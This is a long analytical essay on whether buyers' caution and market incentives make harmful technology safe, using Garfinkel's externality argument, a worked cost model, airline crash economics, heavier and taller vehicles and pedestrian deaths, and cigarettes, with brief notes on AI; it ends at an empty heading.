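# Will the market stop harmful technology? The argument, past cases, and AI whose users do not bear the harm

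## The argument that nobody will build or buy harmful technology

Economists and policy makers have long disagreed about how much of the danger in a new technology the market will remove on its own. It certainly removes some. A firm whose ladders collapse soon loses its customers, and its competitors see why. Some people generalize from cases like this that nobody will pay for a product that hurts them, so nobody will bother to build one. They tend to regard early regulation as a burden with little benefit. People now also make this argument in disputes about artificial intelligence (AI), where firms sell systems whose dangers they do not fully understand.

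Many people who argue that nobody will build or buy harmful technology grant that harmful products sometimes sell, but expect a later invention to reduce the remaining harm, as the seat belt made cars less deadly. A commenter on the essay *Why slow progress is more dangerous than fast progress* objected that not all inventions are like seat belts. The two claims need different evidence. Whether people buy harmful products depends on what they know and what they stand to lose when they choose. A later invention matters only if those choices turn out badly. The claim about buyers, which has a careful defender, therefore comes first.

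### Garfinkel on planes, bridges and viruses

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that an unsafe technology can hardly make the world much worse in expectation if its failures mainly hurt the people who use it. "In expectation" means averaging over good and bad outcomes according to how likely each one is. In his example of flying, if the chance of dying in a crash outweighs what a flight is worth to the passengers, they don't fly and the plane kills nobody. If the chance is small enough for the flight to be worth it, they fly and a few of them die, but passengers as a group still come out ahead.

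The claim is only that there is a limit to how bad things can get on balance, because the people who run the risk can also decline it. A great many people could still die, and planes might never become safe.

A bridge that might collapse is like the plane, since it mostly endangers the people who cross it. Researchers who experiment on a virus get their results, but if the virus escapes from the laboratory and spreads, nearly everyone who falls ill will have had no part in the experiment. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Garfinkel considers externalities essential to any story in which an unsafe technology leaves the world much worse off.

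Among externalities, Garfinkel worries less about those that come from accidents than about those that come from a technology working properly. The more accidents a technology causes, the less anyone wants to develop or use it. Preventing accidents is also largely an engineering problem, and everyone has at least some incentive to solve it. He therefore expects accidental harm to outsiders to fade with time, unless people lose the chance to modify the technology early on, for instance because it has killed everyone. Massive harm to outsiders from a technology that works perfectly has no such tendency to fade, because there is no fault to repair and the users are content.

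Other writers have made the same distinction. The forum post *How can we classify negative effects of new technologies* credits it to the writer Kevin Kelly, who separates problems that arise because a technology does not work perfectly from those that arise because it does. The post also suggests finer categories, such as harmful waste and effects that become bad only at large scale. Karpf, in *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, likewise distinguishes technology that breaks down from technology that works as advertised, but at larger scale.

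### The reply about nuclear-armed bombers

A reader commenting on Garfinkel's post agreed that danger reduces the incentive to use a technology, all else being equal. But all else is often not equal, the reader argued, because people also want to get ahead of each other.

The reader's example came from *Command and Control*, Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons accidents. American officials had to decide how many bombers carrying nuclear weapons, if any, to keep on patrol in the air, and they explicitly traded the risk of accidents against military capability. Several of these bombers crashed, including one in Greenland in 1968, though none of the crashes set off a nuclear explosion. Denmark, whose territory Greenland was, had good reason to want a safer arrangement but no way to get one. It could not build a less risky substitute for the bombers, and the United States violated the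 nuclear-free zone that Denmark declared.

The reader accepted much of Garfinkel's argument. The United States had its own reasons to reduce the danger, and because none of the accidents destroyed the country, it was able to replace the airborne weapons with better missiles and submarines. The reader was less convinced that safety is largely engineering. Checklists, maintenance and an organisation's culture also matter, as does arms control in the case of nuclear weapons. In the accident histories the reader knew, including Chernobyl, people could usually have managed the known weaknesses better, though better engineering was sometimes impossible.

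Garfinkel accepted that people sometimes have good reason to use technologies that make the world worse, but argued that this happens only when several conditions hold together. Each unit of the technology must offer its user a large enough benefit at a small enough personal risk, it must endanger outsiders enough, and its safety must improve slowly enough. He thinks nuclear weapons are unusual because they meet all of these conditions. A state that hopes to deter an invasion will accept risks that no airline passenger would. The weapons are made to kill huge numbers of other people at short notice. Their safety is also hard to improve, because the danger comes more from bad decisions than from malfunctions. Engineers can do little about bad decisions, especially since keeping the weapons ready for use makes such decisions easier to carry out.

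Garfinkel concludes that AI accidents could most easily make the world permanently worse if AI systems resembled superweapons. He finds a threat to humanity's survival much less convincing if AI is an ordinary product that spreads gradually. He does not dismiss the danger, though. In a talk at a London conference, *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI* (2023), he urged his audience to concentrate on "tightrope" scenarios, where careful action can still lead to the safe development and use of advanced AI.

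His answer deals better with the bombers than with rivalry, which also occurs outside weapons. A firm that expects its competitor to release an untested product next month is in the air force's position on a smaller scale. Garfinkel himself gives a much older example in another post on the same forum. Over the past ten thousand years, nobody decided that settled farming should replace hunting and gathering, that slavery should become common or that disease should spread. He writes that no generation really gets to choose the future while competition remains strong. If he is right, the fact that people adopted a technology is weaker evidence that it benefited them than the plane example suggests.

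### The argument as arithmetic

The arithmetic model below is this report's own; Garfinkel's post contains no formula. The model's numbers are invented, and its only purpose is to find out which quantities matter.

Let b be the benefit of one use to the user, the person or organisation that chooses the technology. Let p be the chance that this use ends in an accident. The accident does harm h(user) to the user and h(others) to third parties, meaning anyone harmed who did not choose to use the technology. A user who knows these figures, and cares only about their own side of them, will adopt the technology if

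b > p × h(user)

Society as a whole loses by that use if

b < p × (h(user) + h(others))

Both can be true at once as soon as h(others) is above zero. To see how bad the result can get, take the most dangerous version that users will still accept. They stop when p reaches b / h(user). At that point the expected harm to the user exactly cancels the benefit, and what is left over is the expected harm to everybody else:

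worst expected loss per use = b × h(others) / h(user)

Suppose a use is worth $100 to the user and an accident costs the user $1 million. Users will then accept an accident risk of up to 1 in 10,000 per use. If an accident hurts nobody else, as with Garfinkel's plane, h(others) is $0 and so is the worst expected loss. If an accident also does $10 million of harm to third parties, the worst expected loss is $1,000 per use, ten times what the use is worth to the user. Society starts losing once the risk passes about 1 in 110,000, so at any risk between that figure and 1 in 10,000, each user is acting sensibly but society loses overall.

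The chance of an accident has dropped out of the final formula. Users adjust to it by themselves, so the limit depends on what a use is worth and on how the harm divides between them and everyone else. With the benefit held at $100 and the harm to others at $10 million, the limit moves like this:

| Harm to the user in an accident | Highest risk the user accepts | Worst expected loss per use |
|---|---|---|
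| $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 100 | $100,000 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 10 | $1 million |
| $100 | certainty | $10 million |

In the last row, the user is indifferent even to an accident that is certain to happen. Below $100 the formula no longer applies, because a probability cannot go above 1. Users' caution then no longer limits the loss, and only the size of the harm does. These losses are per use, so a million uses at $1,000 each come to an expected loss of $1 billion.

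Competition changes the same calculation, and it does damage even when accidents hurt only users. Suppose a firm that holds back loses $400 of business to a competitor that adopts the technology. The firm will now accept up to $500 of expected harm to itself for a $100 benefit. Society doesn't gain the $400, which only moves from one firm to another. If every firm reasons this way and adopts, each use can cause a net loss to society of up to $400 on average, and no firm can do better by stopping alone.

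The model can also include harm that occurs without accidents. If the technology does a fixed amount of harm to third parties every time it works, that harm doesn't change the user's decision, however large it is. It also remains even if engineers reduce p to zero. This is the reasoning behind Garfinkel's greater worry about technologies that function properly.

### Costs to others and costs the chooser misjudges

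*Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry* (Lee, 2022) defines externalities as benefits and harms that a decision maker, such as an inventor, imposes on third parties "without charge or compensation". Its examples of technologies that produce a lot of both include social media and autonomous vehicles. If users had to compensate third parties in full for every accident, h(others) would become part of h(user), and the worst expected loss would fall back to zero. Each accident would do as much harm as before, but users would stop taking risks that were not worth it.

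The people concerned can sometimes arrange such payments themselves. A joiner with a noisy saw can negotiate with two neighbours, but a factory cannot bargain with every resident of a city about its smoke. Customers who want cleaner air still have a reason to buy from a factory without filters, because its goods are cheaper and a single purchase hardly changes the air.

Users can also overlook or misjudge a harm to themselves, which is called an internality. In the earlier example, an accident costs the user $1 million and hurts nobody else. If users notice only a tenth of the risk they run, they will accept a true risk of 1 in 1,000. They then take on $1,000 of expected harm for $100 of benefit, an average loss of $900 per use. Garfinkel's plane example doesn't include this problem because the passengers know the odds.

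In March 2026, two American juries, one in California and one in New Mexico, held the social media companies Meta and YouTube responsible for harm to their users, including addiction, anxiety and depression. Parthasarathy (2026), in *"Sacrifice subjects" and a proposal for people-first technology regulation*, interprets the verdicts as a finding that the companies designed unsafe products and ignored the risks even after they were clear. The injured people were users, the group that buyers' caution should be most likely to protect. The verdicts concern particular plaintiffs and do not establish that the average user is worse off for having an account, but they make it hard to treat continued use as proof of benefit, especially when a product can be addictive.

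### When safety pays the firm

Firms may also make their products safe because it is profitable. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and essayist at the Astera Institute, calls this market-supplied safety. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes a loop in which a product hurts its buyers quickly and visibly, sales suffer, and competitors learn from the failure and build something safer. In many markets firms anticipate this, so the first version on sale is already very safe. Nielsen gives food and toys as examples, and mentions in passing that there is often "a regulatory assist". That is quite a large concession, because in an industry with inspectors and compulsory recalls, it is hard to know how much of the safety customers brought about.

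The loop has operated on AI too. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter, and users quickly taught it to produce racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. This immediately and publicly embarrassed Microsoft itself. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) says the episode was one of the things that pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to develop training methods that suppress such behaviour. He regards much of the technical work on aligning AI with its users' wishes as safety that the market supplies in this way.

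Buyers of AI also hold back. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as spreading slowly in areas where safety is critical. The model gives reason to expect this restraint from an organisation that has to answer for its own mistakes, but not from a user whose mistakes harm someone else.

For the market to do well, Nielsen argues, consumers must bear the harm themselves, and the harm must be immediate and easy to see and trace. The market struggles when a harm takes so long to appear that people fail to connect it with the product, as happened with asbestos and cigarettes and happens with sugar. It also struggles when the harm falls on third parties or on everyone together, as with polluted rivers, fire and carbon dioxide. The longer list in his 2024 essay includes harm spread so thinly that no one person has much reason to object, harm of a kind in which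 it is hard to establish property rights, and damage to norms or values.

Economically minded people tend to group all of this under "externalities". Nielsen thinks this oversimplifies, and his own examples support him. Smokers and people who eat too much added sugar are harmed by products they themselves buy, so a regulator who looked only for injured bystanders would miss most of the harm these products do.

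Nielsen's best illustration of safety that individual buyers would not pay enough for is fire. A householder who saves money on wiring endangers the neighbours too. Nielsen observes that people have responded by changing the surroundings, through fire-resistant materials, detection and building codes, rather than by trying to make matches safe. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Many of those who pay for the fire code dislike it. Even the seat belt, the model of a helpful later invention, depended partly on such rules, since many car companies opposed seat-belt laws for a long time.

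Nielsen and Garfinkel agree about planes but differ about harm to outsiders. Garfinkel expects such harm to shrink when it comes from accidents, since everyone has some incentive to prevent them. Nielsen expects it to persist until people build something outside the market to deal with it, such as a clean-air law or an international treaty. The case of the bombers over Greenland supports Nielsen's view, at least for the years in which they flew. Everyone had some incentive to make the bombers safer, but a shared incentive may still be too weak among those able to act on it. Denmark had the strongest incentive but no ability to act, while the United States was able to act but also had a rival to consider.

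The bombers did eventually land, and Nielsen is fairly hopeful about such repairs. He argues that people have made considerable progress on acid rain, the ozone layer and even nuclear war by closing the safety loop outside the market, and that they have responded better when they foresaw a worse threat. This kind of response depends heavily on foresight. People who disagree about whether a danger exists will not respond to it together, and Nielsen says some companies are already sowing doubt about the dangers of very advanced AI because it serves their interests.

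### Five conditions

The claim about buyers is sound under five conditions. Garfinkel states some of them, others follow from the arithmetic, and Nielsen's list of market failures confirms most of them from the opposite direction. When all five hold, we can expect a harmful product to fail or improve without anyone forcing the change. That expectation is no longer justified if any one of them fails. The product may still get safer, but a law, a lawsuit, a scientific discovery or a change of taste probably contributed, and the product's history should show which.

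1. The chooser bears the harm. This is the ratio in the formula, and the size of the danger matters less than how the danger divides. An organisation can fail the condition while appearing to meet it. A mine owner who buys a dusty cutting machine is the user, and the miner who breathes the dust may have had no say in the purchase.

2. The chooser sees the harm in time. "In time" means before the purchase, or at least early enough that stopping still helps. A harm that arrives thirty years later can be perfectly well known to science and still do little to guide someone who is deciding today, and by the time it is visible in their own body the choice is long past.

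3. The chooser can refuse without losing to a rival. Here the chooser may understand the danger completely. The American officials who kept nuclear weapons in the air knew that aircraft crash. Knowledge does not help much if the price of caution is falling behind, and a firm in that position may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone while doing nothing about the danger by itself.

4. The chooser cannot leave the bill to others. Harm may begin with the chooser, or the law may assign it to the chooser, and the cost can still move on afterwards to a public hospital or to creditors. Suppose the law requires the user in the example to pay for the whole $11 million that an accident costs, but the user's losses stop at $2 million because there is nothing more to collect. The remaining $9 million stays with other people, and the worst expected loss per use comes to $450. That is less than half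 of the earlier $1,000 and still four and a half times the benefit.

5. The makers and users can still change the product afterwards. Markets learn from accidents, so there must be somebody left to learn and something left to alter. The United States could replace its airborne bombs because no crash had destroyed the country first. A laboratory can redesign its air filters after a virus escapes, but it cannot call the virus back.

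## Airliners and large cars: safety for the buyer and safety for others

Commercial flying, Garfinkel's own example, is the best case for the view that buyers' caution makes technology safe. The crew share the passengers' danger, and the airline loses an expensive aircraft in a crash. Nielsen estimates that deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 over the past 50 years.

Some of the lessons came from disasters. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, entered service in 1952, and three Comets soon broke up in mid-air. De Havilland responded by strengthening the cabin, the windows and the other openings against metal fatigue. Nielsen originally wrote that the cabin expanded and contracted on every flight, that cracks spread from the corners of the square windows until the fuselage burst, and that the industry learned to make windows round. In March 2026 he added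 a correction, because a reader had told him that the square windows were not the problem and that the popular version comes from a misreading of the accident report.

The correction does little to weaken Nielsen's argument, since the crashes still led to a sturdier aircraft. But it draws attention to the accident report. Other manufacturers could learn from the Comet because government investigators worked out why it broke up and published their findings.

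Boeing's 737 MAX is a harder case. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that business pressure had led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. The version in the MAX differed in key ways that pilots did not know about. After the second crash, aviation authorities grounded the entire fleet for well over a year.

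Nielsen says Boeing's losses, which ran to billions of dollars, show safety working well. He has a point about the future, because every aircraft maker has now seen how much Boeing lost. But the prospect of such losses did not prevent the first crash, or the second one five months later. Passengers could not have spotted the fault when they booked. Much of Boeing's loss also came from the grounding, which regulators ordered.

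Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could make any. He chose rear-facing seats, which are very slightly safer, but airlines won't install them because passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this as a sign of strong market demand for safety, presumably because so little else was left to fix. It also shows customers refusing a safety improvement and airlines going along with them.

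### What a crash costs an airline

If customers enforce safety, an airline that crashes should lose a lot of business. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, tested this on American airlines. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of an accident, but an airline cannot insure itself against passengers staying away, so they compared demand after crashes with the demand they would otherwise have expected. They found little or no effect before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes, and only weak signs of one for later crashes. The airlines' shares did lose value, by $4.5 million on average, or $45,000 per death if a crash killed 100 people, but this was small compared with the total cost to society.

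The economist Ian Savage's review of this research, *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, puts the American loss of demand after a crash at 10–15% of one month's traffic. In Taiwan, between 1981 and 1999, an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its traffic for two and a half months on average, or a little over half a month's traffic in total. Its competitors temporarily lost about 5% of theirs. These figures may understate passengers' reactions, because an airline may cut its fares after a crash to win people back.

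Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in airline share prices after accidents. They attributed these movements to short-term traders and concluded that the market gives airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

Savage argues that the response is weak because passengers can't judge how safe an airline is. They can compare fares and legroom, but crashes are so rare that an airline's recent record is a poor guide to its risk, which even safety professionals find hard to measure. Statisticians cannot tell the safety records of most mainstream American airlines apart. Airlines also consider it unseemly to advertise a lower crash rate, and doing so might scare people off flying. An airline that spent more on safety than its competitors would therefore struggle to charge higher fares for it.

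In theory, all airlines in such a market should cut safety to the cheapest level. Savage's model shows that this level is well above zero. Let S be the chance that a flight avoids a crash, e(S) the cost of the precautions needed to reach that chance, and D the airline's own loss if the plane does crash. The expected safety cost of a flight is then

e(S) + (1 − S) × D

An airline's combined cost of precautions and expected crash losses is lowest when one more dollar of precautions saves exactly one dollar of expected losses. The airline would want to be that safe even if its passengers knew nothing about its safety. Its losses from a crash include the aircraft, the effect on future insurance premiums, and whatever compensation the law makes it pay to passengers and people on the ground. Stricter liability therefore makes flying safer even if no customer notices, although insurance weakens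 the effect unless premiums reflect how careful the airline is. An airline close to bankruptcy may take fewer precautions, because it saves money today and can leave the losses from a later crash to its creditors.

Savage finds that, in practice, not all airlines offer only the minimum level of safety. Passengers can recognise a notoriously unsafe airline, even if they may not be able to rank the ordinary ones. They are also unusually afraid of plane crashes. In a 1978 study of how people perceive 30 common risks, commercial aviation received the highest score for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles. This fear gives the whole industry a reason to be safe and governments a reason to require it.

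Governments do not let an airliner carry paying passengers until an aviation authority has certified its design, and official investigators publish the causes of crashes. Every modern airline industry has these institutions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fiftyfold improvement in safety the market would have produced alone. The studies of demand suggest that the fear of losing customers after a crash explains a fairly small part of it. It also helps that nearly everyone with power over an aircraft loses something when it crashes. Regulators and manufacturers may disagree about a particular subsystem, but they agree that passenger deaths matter.

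### The heavier car

Like an airliner, a car endangers its occupants, but it also endangers people in other cars and on foot. Crash tests addressed the safety of occupants first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has published crash-test results for new cars since the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has published its own ratings since the 1990s. Buyers can now compare two models in a minute without knowing anything about car design, and carmakers design their cars to do well in the tests. Over the same decades, the law began to require airbags and stronger doors.

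Buyers also bought larger vehicles for protection. *Pounds that Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2011) reports that the average new light vehicle in the United States weighed about 4,060 pounds in 1975, 3,228 pounds in 1980, and about 4,060 pounds again by 2005. The average vehicle also grew about 8 inches taller over 30 years, according to IIHS figures in The National Law Review's *Study*.

The economist Michelle White calls this an arms race. In *The “Arms Race” on American Roads* (2002), she imagines a town with 1,000 vehicles and 10 two-vehicle crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if one is light and the other heavy. When every vehicle is light, crashes cost the town $150 a year. As people switch to heavy vehicles, the annual cost peaks at $190 when 40% are heavy, then falls to $100 when all of them are.

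The town would therefore be safest if everyone drove a heavy vehicle. But real roads never reach that point, because pedestrians and cyclists cannot become heavier. A family that keeps its small car while the neighbours buy large ones is in more danger than before. The argument about buyers requires, among other things, that a buyer can refuse to join in without losing out, and this family cannot.

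White then measured the effect using American police reports from 1995 to 1999. She estimated how the chance of a death in one vehicle depended on the kind of vehicle that hit it, allowing for weather, darkness, type of road, speeding, drivers' ages and seat belts. She used the results to study what happens when people replace cars with "light trucks", the American category that covers pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles (SUVs). In the 2002 version, the switch prevented 1,400 crashes a year that would have killed the trucks' occupants and caused 3,700 that killed other people, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. In the final version, published in a journal (White 2004), the ratio is 4.3 to 1 or more. She estimates there that every million light trucks that replace cars kill between 34 and 93 more people outside the trucks each year. The ratio evidently depends a good deal on the details of the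 method, but in both versions most of the harm falls on others.

White's data included the type of each vehicle but not its weight. Anderson and Auffhammer determined the weights from vehicle identification numbers in police reports from eight states. They estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 47%, and by more if the heavier vehicle is a light truck.

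Anderson and Auffhammer found that when two vehicles of equal weight collide, their weight does not predict deaths. This is evidence against the objection that reckless people may prefer heavy vehicles, because crashes between two heavy vehicles should then be deadlier than crashes between two light ones. In the journal version, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) estimate the added risk at 40–50% and the total harm to others at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of 97 cents per gallon of fuel.

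Economists disagree about whether a heavier fleet causes more deaths overall. Some have argued that fuel-economy rules, by making cars lighter, caused between 2,200 and 3,900 additional deaths over ten years. White objects that such studies rely on totals for whole regions over many years, during which seat belts and airbags were also spreading. Anderson and Auffhammer think a lighter fleet might change the number of deaths only a little, and that the main waste is the money people spend on large vehicles to protect themselves from each other. They compare this spending to everyone in a stadium standing up and nobody seeing any better.

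A buyer who chooses a large car over a small one pays for very little of the added danger to others, though in principle liability and insurance could make drivers pay for it. Drivers are liable only if they were negligent, and few could afford to pay for a death. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million in its cost-benefit analyses. Yet 44 states required $25,000 or less of insurance for each person injured, less than half of one percent of that value, and two states required none.

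The safety benefit of extra weight for buyers now seems to be running out. According to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2025), IIHS found that weight beyond roughly 4,000 pounds gives occupants no significant extra protection. The average American car already weighs about 4,100 pounds, so many people who choose an even heavier vehicle for safety are probably paying for protection they won't get.

### Tall bonnets and dark roads

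A car's weight matters much less for pedestrian safety, since even a small car far outweighs a person. The height of the front matters more because it determines which part of the body the car hits. A low, sloping front tends to roll a person onto the bonnet. A tall front is more likely to strike the chest and throw the person to the ground, as IIHS (2023) explained to NHTSA.

In *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*, Hu, Monfort and Cicchino (2024) examined 17,897 crashes in seven states, each between one vehicle and one pedestrian, and measured the fronts of 2,958 vehicle models from photographs. Compared with low, sloping fronts, tall fronts (those with a front edge more than 40 inches off the ground) raised the pedestrian's risk of death by 43.6% if they were blunt and by 45.4% if they sloped. Blunt fronts of medium height raised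 it by 25.6%.

Speed makes the difference larger. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) covers 202 crashes for which researchers had the speed of impact:

| Speed of impact | Chance of serious injury, typical car | Chance of serious injury, typical pickup |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 9% | 11% |
| 27 mph | 30% | 62% |
| 35 mph | 52% | 91% |

Deaths followed the same pattern, but with so few crashes the result was not statistically significant. The American car figures were close to those from German crashes, so the pickups may account for much of the difference between the two countries.

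Pedestrian deaths have risen while vehicles have grown larger. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) gives federal counts of 5,496 deaths in 2015, a peak of 7,593 in 2022 and 7,080 in 2024. Pedestrian deaths rose by 29% between 2015 and 2024, while all other road deaths rose by about 7%. For 2025, the report projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths from the states' own counts, which run slightly higher than the federal ones. That would be the third yearly fall in a row, but deaths would still be 5% above their 2019 level.

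According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Pedestrian Fatalities on Urban Arterial Roads at Night* (2025), virtually the entire increase in pedestrian deaths since 2009 happened in darkness, and most of it on urban arterials, the wide through roads of American cities. SUVs and pickups are as tall by day as at night, so something besides their spread must have changed. Their height could still contribute if drivers see people later at night and hit them at higher speeds.

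Phones are an obvious possible cause of the rise in American pedestrian deaths. Jackson and colleagues report that recorded distraction rose among both drivers and pedestrians between 2019 and 2024, but no blood test can detect distraction after a crash, and states have been recording it more aggressively. People in other comparable countries have phones too, yet Badger, Blatt and Katz (2023), in *Why Are So Many American Pedestrians Dying at Night?*, found no similar pattern there, and pedestrian deaths had generally been falling in places like Canada and Australia. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety also cites a comparison of 30 developed countries between 2010 and 2017, in which the United States had the largest increase and 24 countries had decreases. Phones may have contributed, but they would need to combine with something peculiar to the United States to explain this difference.

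American roads are dangerous to walk along. In 2024, 63% of pedestrian deaths on known types of road happened on arterials, and 62% of all pedestrian deaths happened where there was no sidewalk. Police recorded speeding in only about 8% of the deaths, but that figure counts only drivers above the limit, so it leaves out a driver who hits someone at 45 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit. In the IIHS crashes, the risk of death was 1% at 20 mph, 19% at 35 mph and over 80% at 50 mph. However, the arterials were there before 2009, so they explain the rise in deaths since then less well than they explain where the deaths happen.

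American crashes involving pedestrians have also become deadlier. About 4% were fatal in 2015 and about 10% in 2024, though these percentages come from a sample of police reports, so the true increase may be smaller. If distraction only caused more crashes of the usual kind, the percentage should have stayed roughly the same. Taller vehicles and faster impacts fit the change better.

According to The Drive, The New York Times estimated that 200 to 400 fewer pedestrians would die each year if vehicles had stayed about the same size over the past quarter-century. This is about 10% of the recent increase in pedestrian deaths. The estimate is probably low, partly because it leaves out deaths in driveways and car parks, but most of the increase still seems to have other causes. The deaths that size does cause are a clear market failure, because they have continued for years without making the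 vehicles harder to sell.

### Rules for the front of the car

European law has required new car models to pass pedestrian impact tests since the mid-2000s. Europe's crash-rating programme, Euro NCAP, also scores cars on how well they protect pedestrians. *Review of Literature Addressing Effects of Pedestrian Safety-Related Test Requirements* (Frazier and Flanders, 2025), written for NHTSA, found few studies of what such tests achieve on real roads, but those few mostly found that pedestrians fared better afterwards. Several studies link high Euro NCAP pedestrian scores with fewer severe injuries and deaths, but this is only a correlation, and cars with high scores may also have better brakes. In Japan, a 2005 rule on head impacts against bonnets reduced injuries from some kinds of vehicle, including minivans.

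Comparing the same models across countries is more revealing. Frazier and Flanders found one study that tested American versions of cars against their foreign counterparts. Some American versions kept the design that met European standards, but where the designs differed, some did worse in tests of head and leg injuries. Their manufacturers knew how to build the safer front, since they were already selling it elsewhere. The three best-selling models in the United States in 2022 were all pickups that neither the European nor the Japanese rating programme had tested.

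In 2023 NHTSA proposed adding pedestrian protection to its new-car rating programme. IIHS objected that the proposed tests ignored the danger of a tall front throwing people to the ground. IIHS also says the programme would not account for larger vehicles' outsize role in pedestrian deaths. A tall pickup with a soft enough bonnet might therefore score well.

Ratings may also work less well for pedestrians than they did for occupants. Buyers had a selfish reason to look up how well a car would protect them, but choosing a car for its pedestrian score means paying for a stranger's safety. In 2024, NHTSA proposed a binding standard for pedestrian head impacts, which would apply to new cars whether or not buyers cared about pedestrian safety.

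## Cigarettes: a harm that reaches the buyer decades later

Cigarettes harm bystanders, as tall pickups do, but most of the people they kill are smokers. Yet cigarettes did not change as quickly as the Comet did, so harm to the buyer is not enough to make a product fail or improve. Rolling machines made cigarettes cheap from the 1880s, and two world wars spread the habit among soldiers. By 1950, 80% of British men smoked (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). Smoking still kills nearly 500,000 Americans a year, according to the head of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (Richardson, 2026, *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025*).

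### How researchers found the harm

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, and others suspected car exhaust or dust from tarred roads. Two German studies had linked the disease to cigarettes in 1939 and 1943, but English-speaking scientists rarely cited them until much later, partly because of the war, as *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* explains.

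In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) used a case-control design, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients. For each lung cancer patient, an interviewer also questioned a patient without cancer who was of the same sex and five-year age group and usually in the same hospital. This produced 709 pairs, 649 of them pairs of men.

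Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never been smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. By these counts, the odds of having been a smoker were about 14 times as high in the cancer group. Among the smokers, 26.0% of those with lung cancer had smoked the equivalent of at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without cancer.

Interviewers who knew the diagnosis might have pressed the cancer patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check this because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 other patients had lung cancer. Those patients reported much the same smoking habits as the other patients without the disease, so the interviewers' expectations had not distorted the answers. An American study by Wynder and Graham, also from 1950, similarly found that 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with about 14.6% of other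 hospital patients.

Doll and Hill's figures also help explain why smokers had not noticed the danger themselves. Nearly 96% of the men without cancer had smoked too, so an ordinary man knew few lifelong non-smokers to compare himself with. The disease also appeared 20 to 50 years after the habit began. Airline passengers hear about a crash the same day, but a smoker in 1920 had to wait until the 1940s for the evidence, and even then it took statistical analysis to detect the link.

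Smokers who learned of the danger in middle age could still benefit from quitting. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll and colleagues, 2004) reports on a 50-year study of British male doctors. Those who kept smoking died about ten years younger than non-smokers. Those who stopped at 50 regained about six of those years, and those who stopped at 30 regained nearly all of them.

### What the companies knew

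In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response to growing alarm about smoking. Much of the public evidence about the campaign that followed comes from *United States v. Philip Morris*, the government's civil racketeering case. A federal judge ruled against the companies in 2006, with more than 4,000 findings of fact, and an appeals court upheld the ruling on liability in 2009. The Department of Justice summarises the findings in its later brief to the Supreme Court, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*.

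The companies agreed in 1953 not to compete, at least openly, by suggesting that their own cigarettes were less risky than their rivals'. Market-supplied safety, as Nielsen calls it, depends on this kind of competition.

In January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. They said they believed their products were not harmful to health and promised to fund objective research. By then they had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, had persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. For more than forty years they maintained that the link with disease was an open question. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that this gave smokers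 "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

The judge also found that the companies understood addiction better than the public or the regulators did, and that they manipulated nicotine to sustain it. But the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that the government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately chosen not to market less hazardous cigarettes.

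By 1964, when the US Surgeon General published a report on smoking and health, the evidence no longer depended on hospital interviews. The report's committee had seven cohort studies, which record people's habits first and then track who dies. Smokers in these studies died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The committee rejected two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers, because they compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and did not record which workers smoked.

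Smoking among American adults then fell slowly, as official surveys show:

| Year | Adults who smoked |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% |
| 1980 | 33.2% |
| 1990 | 25.5% |
| 1998 | 24.1% |
| 2010 | 19.3% |
| 2024 | 9.9% |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 9.1% |

Gallup's August 2026 poll put the U.S. cigarette smoking rate at 11%, matching its record low (Brenan, 2026, *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*). In the United Kingdom, 9.8% of adults smoked in 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK*.

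### Did smokers choose the risk?

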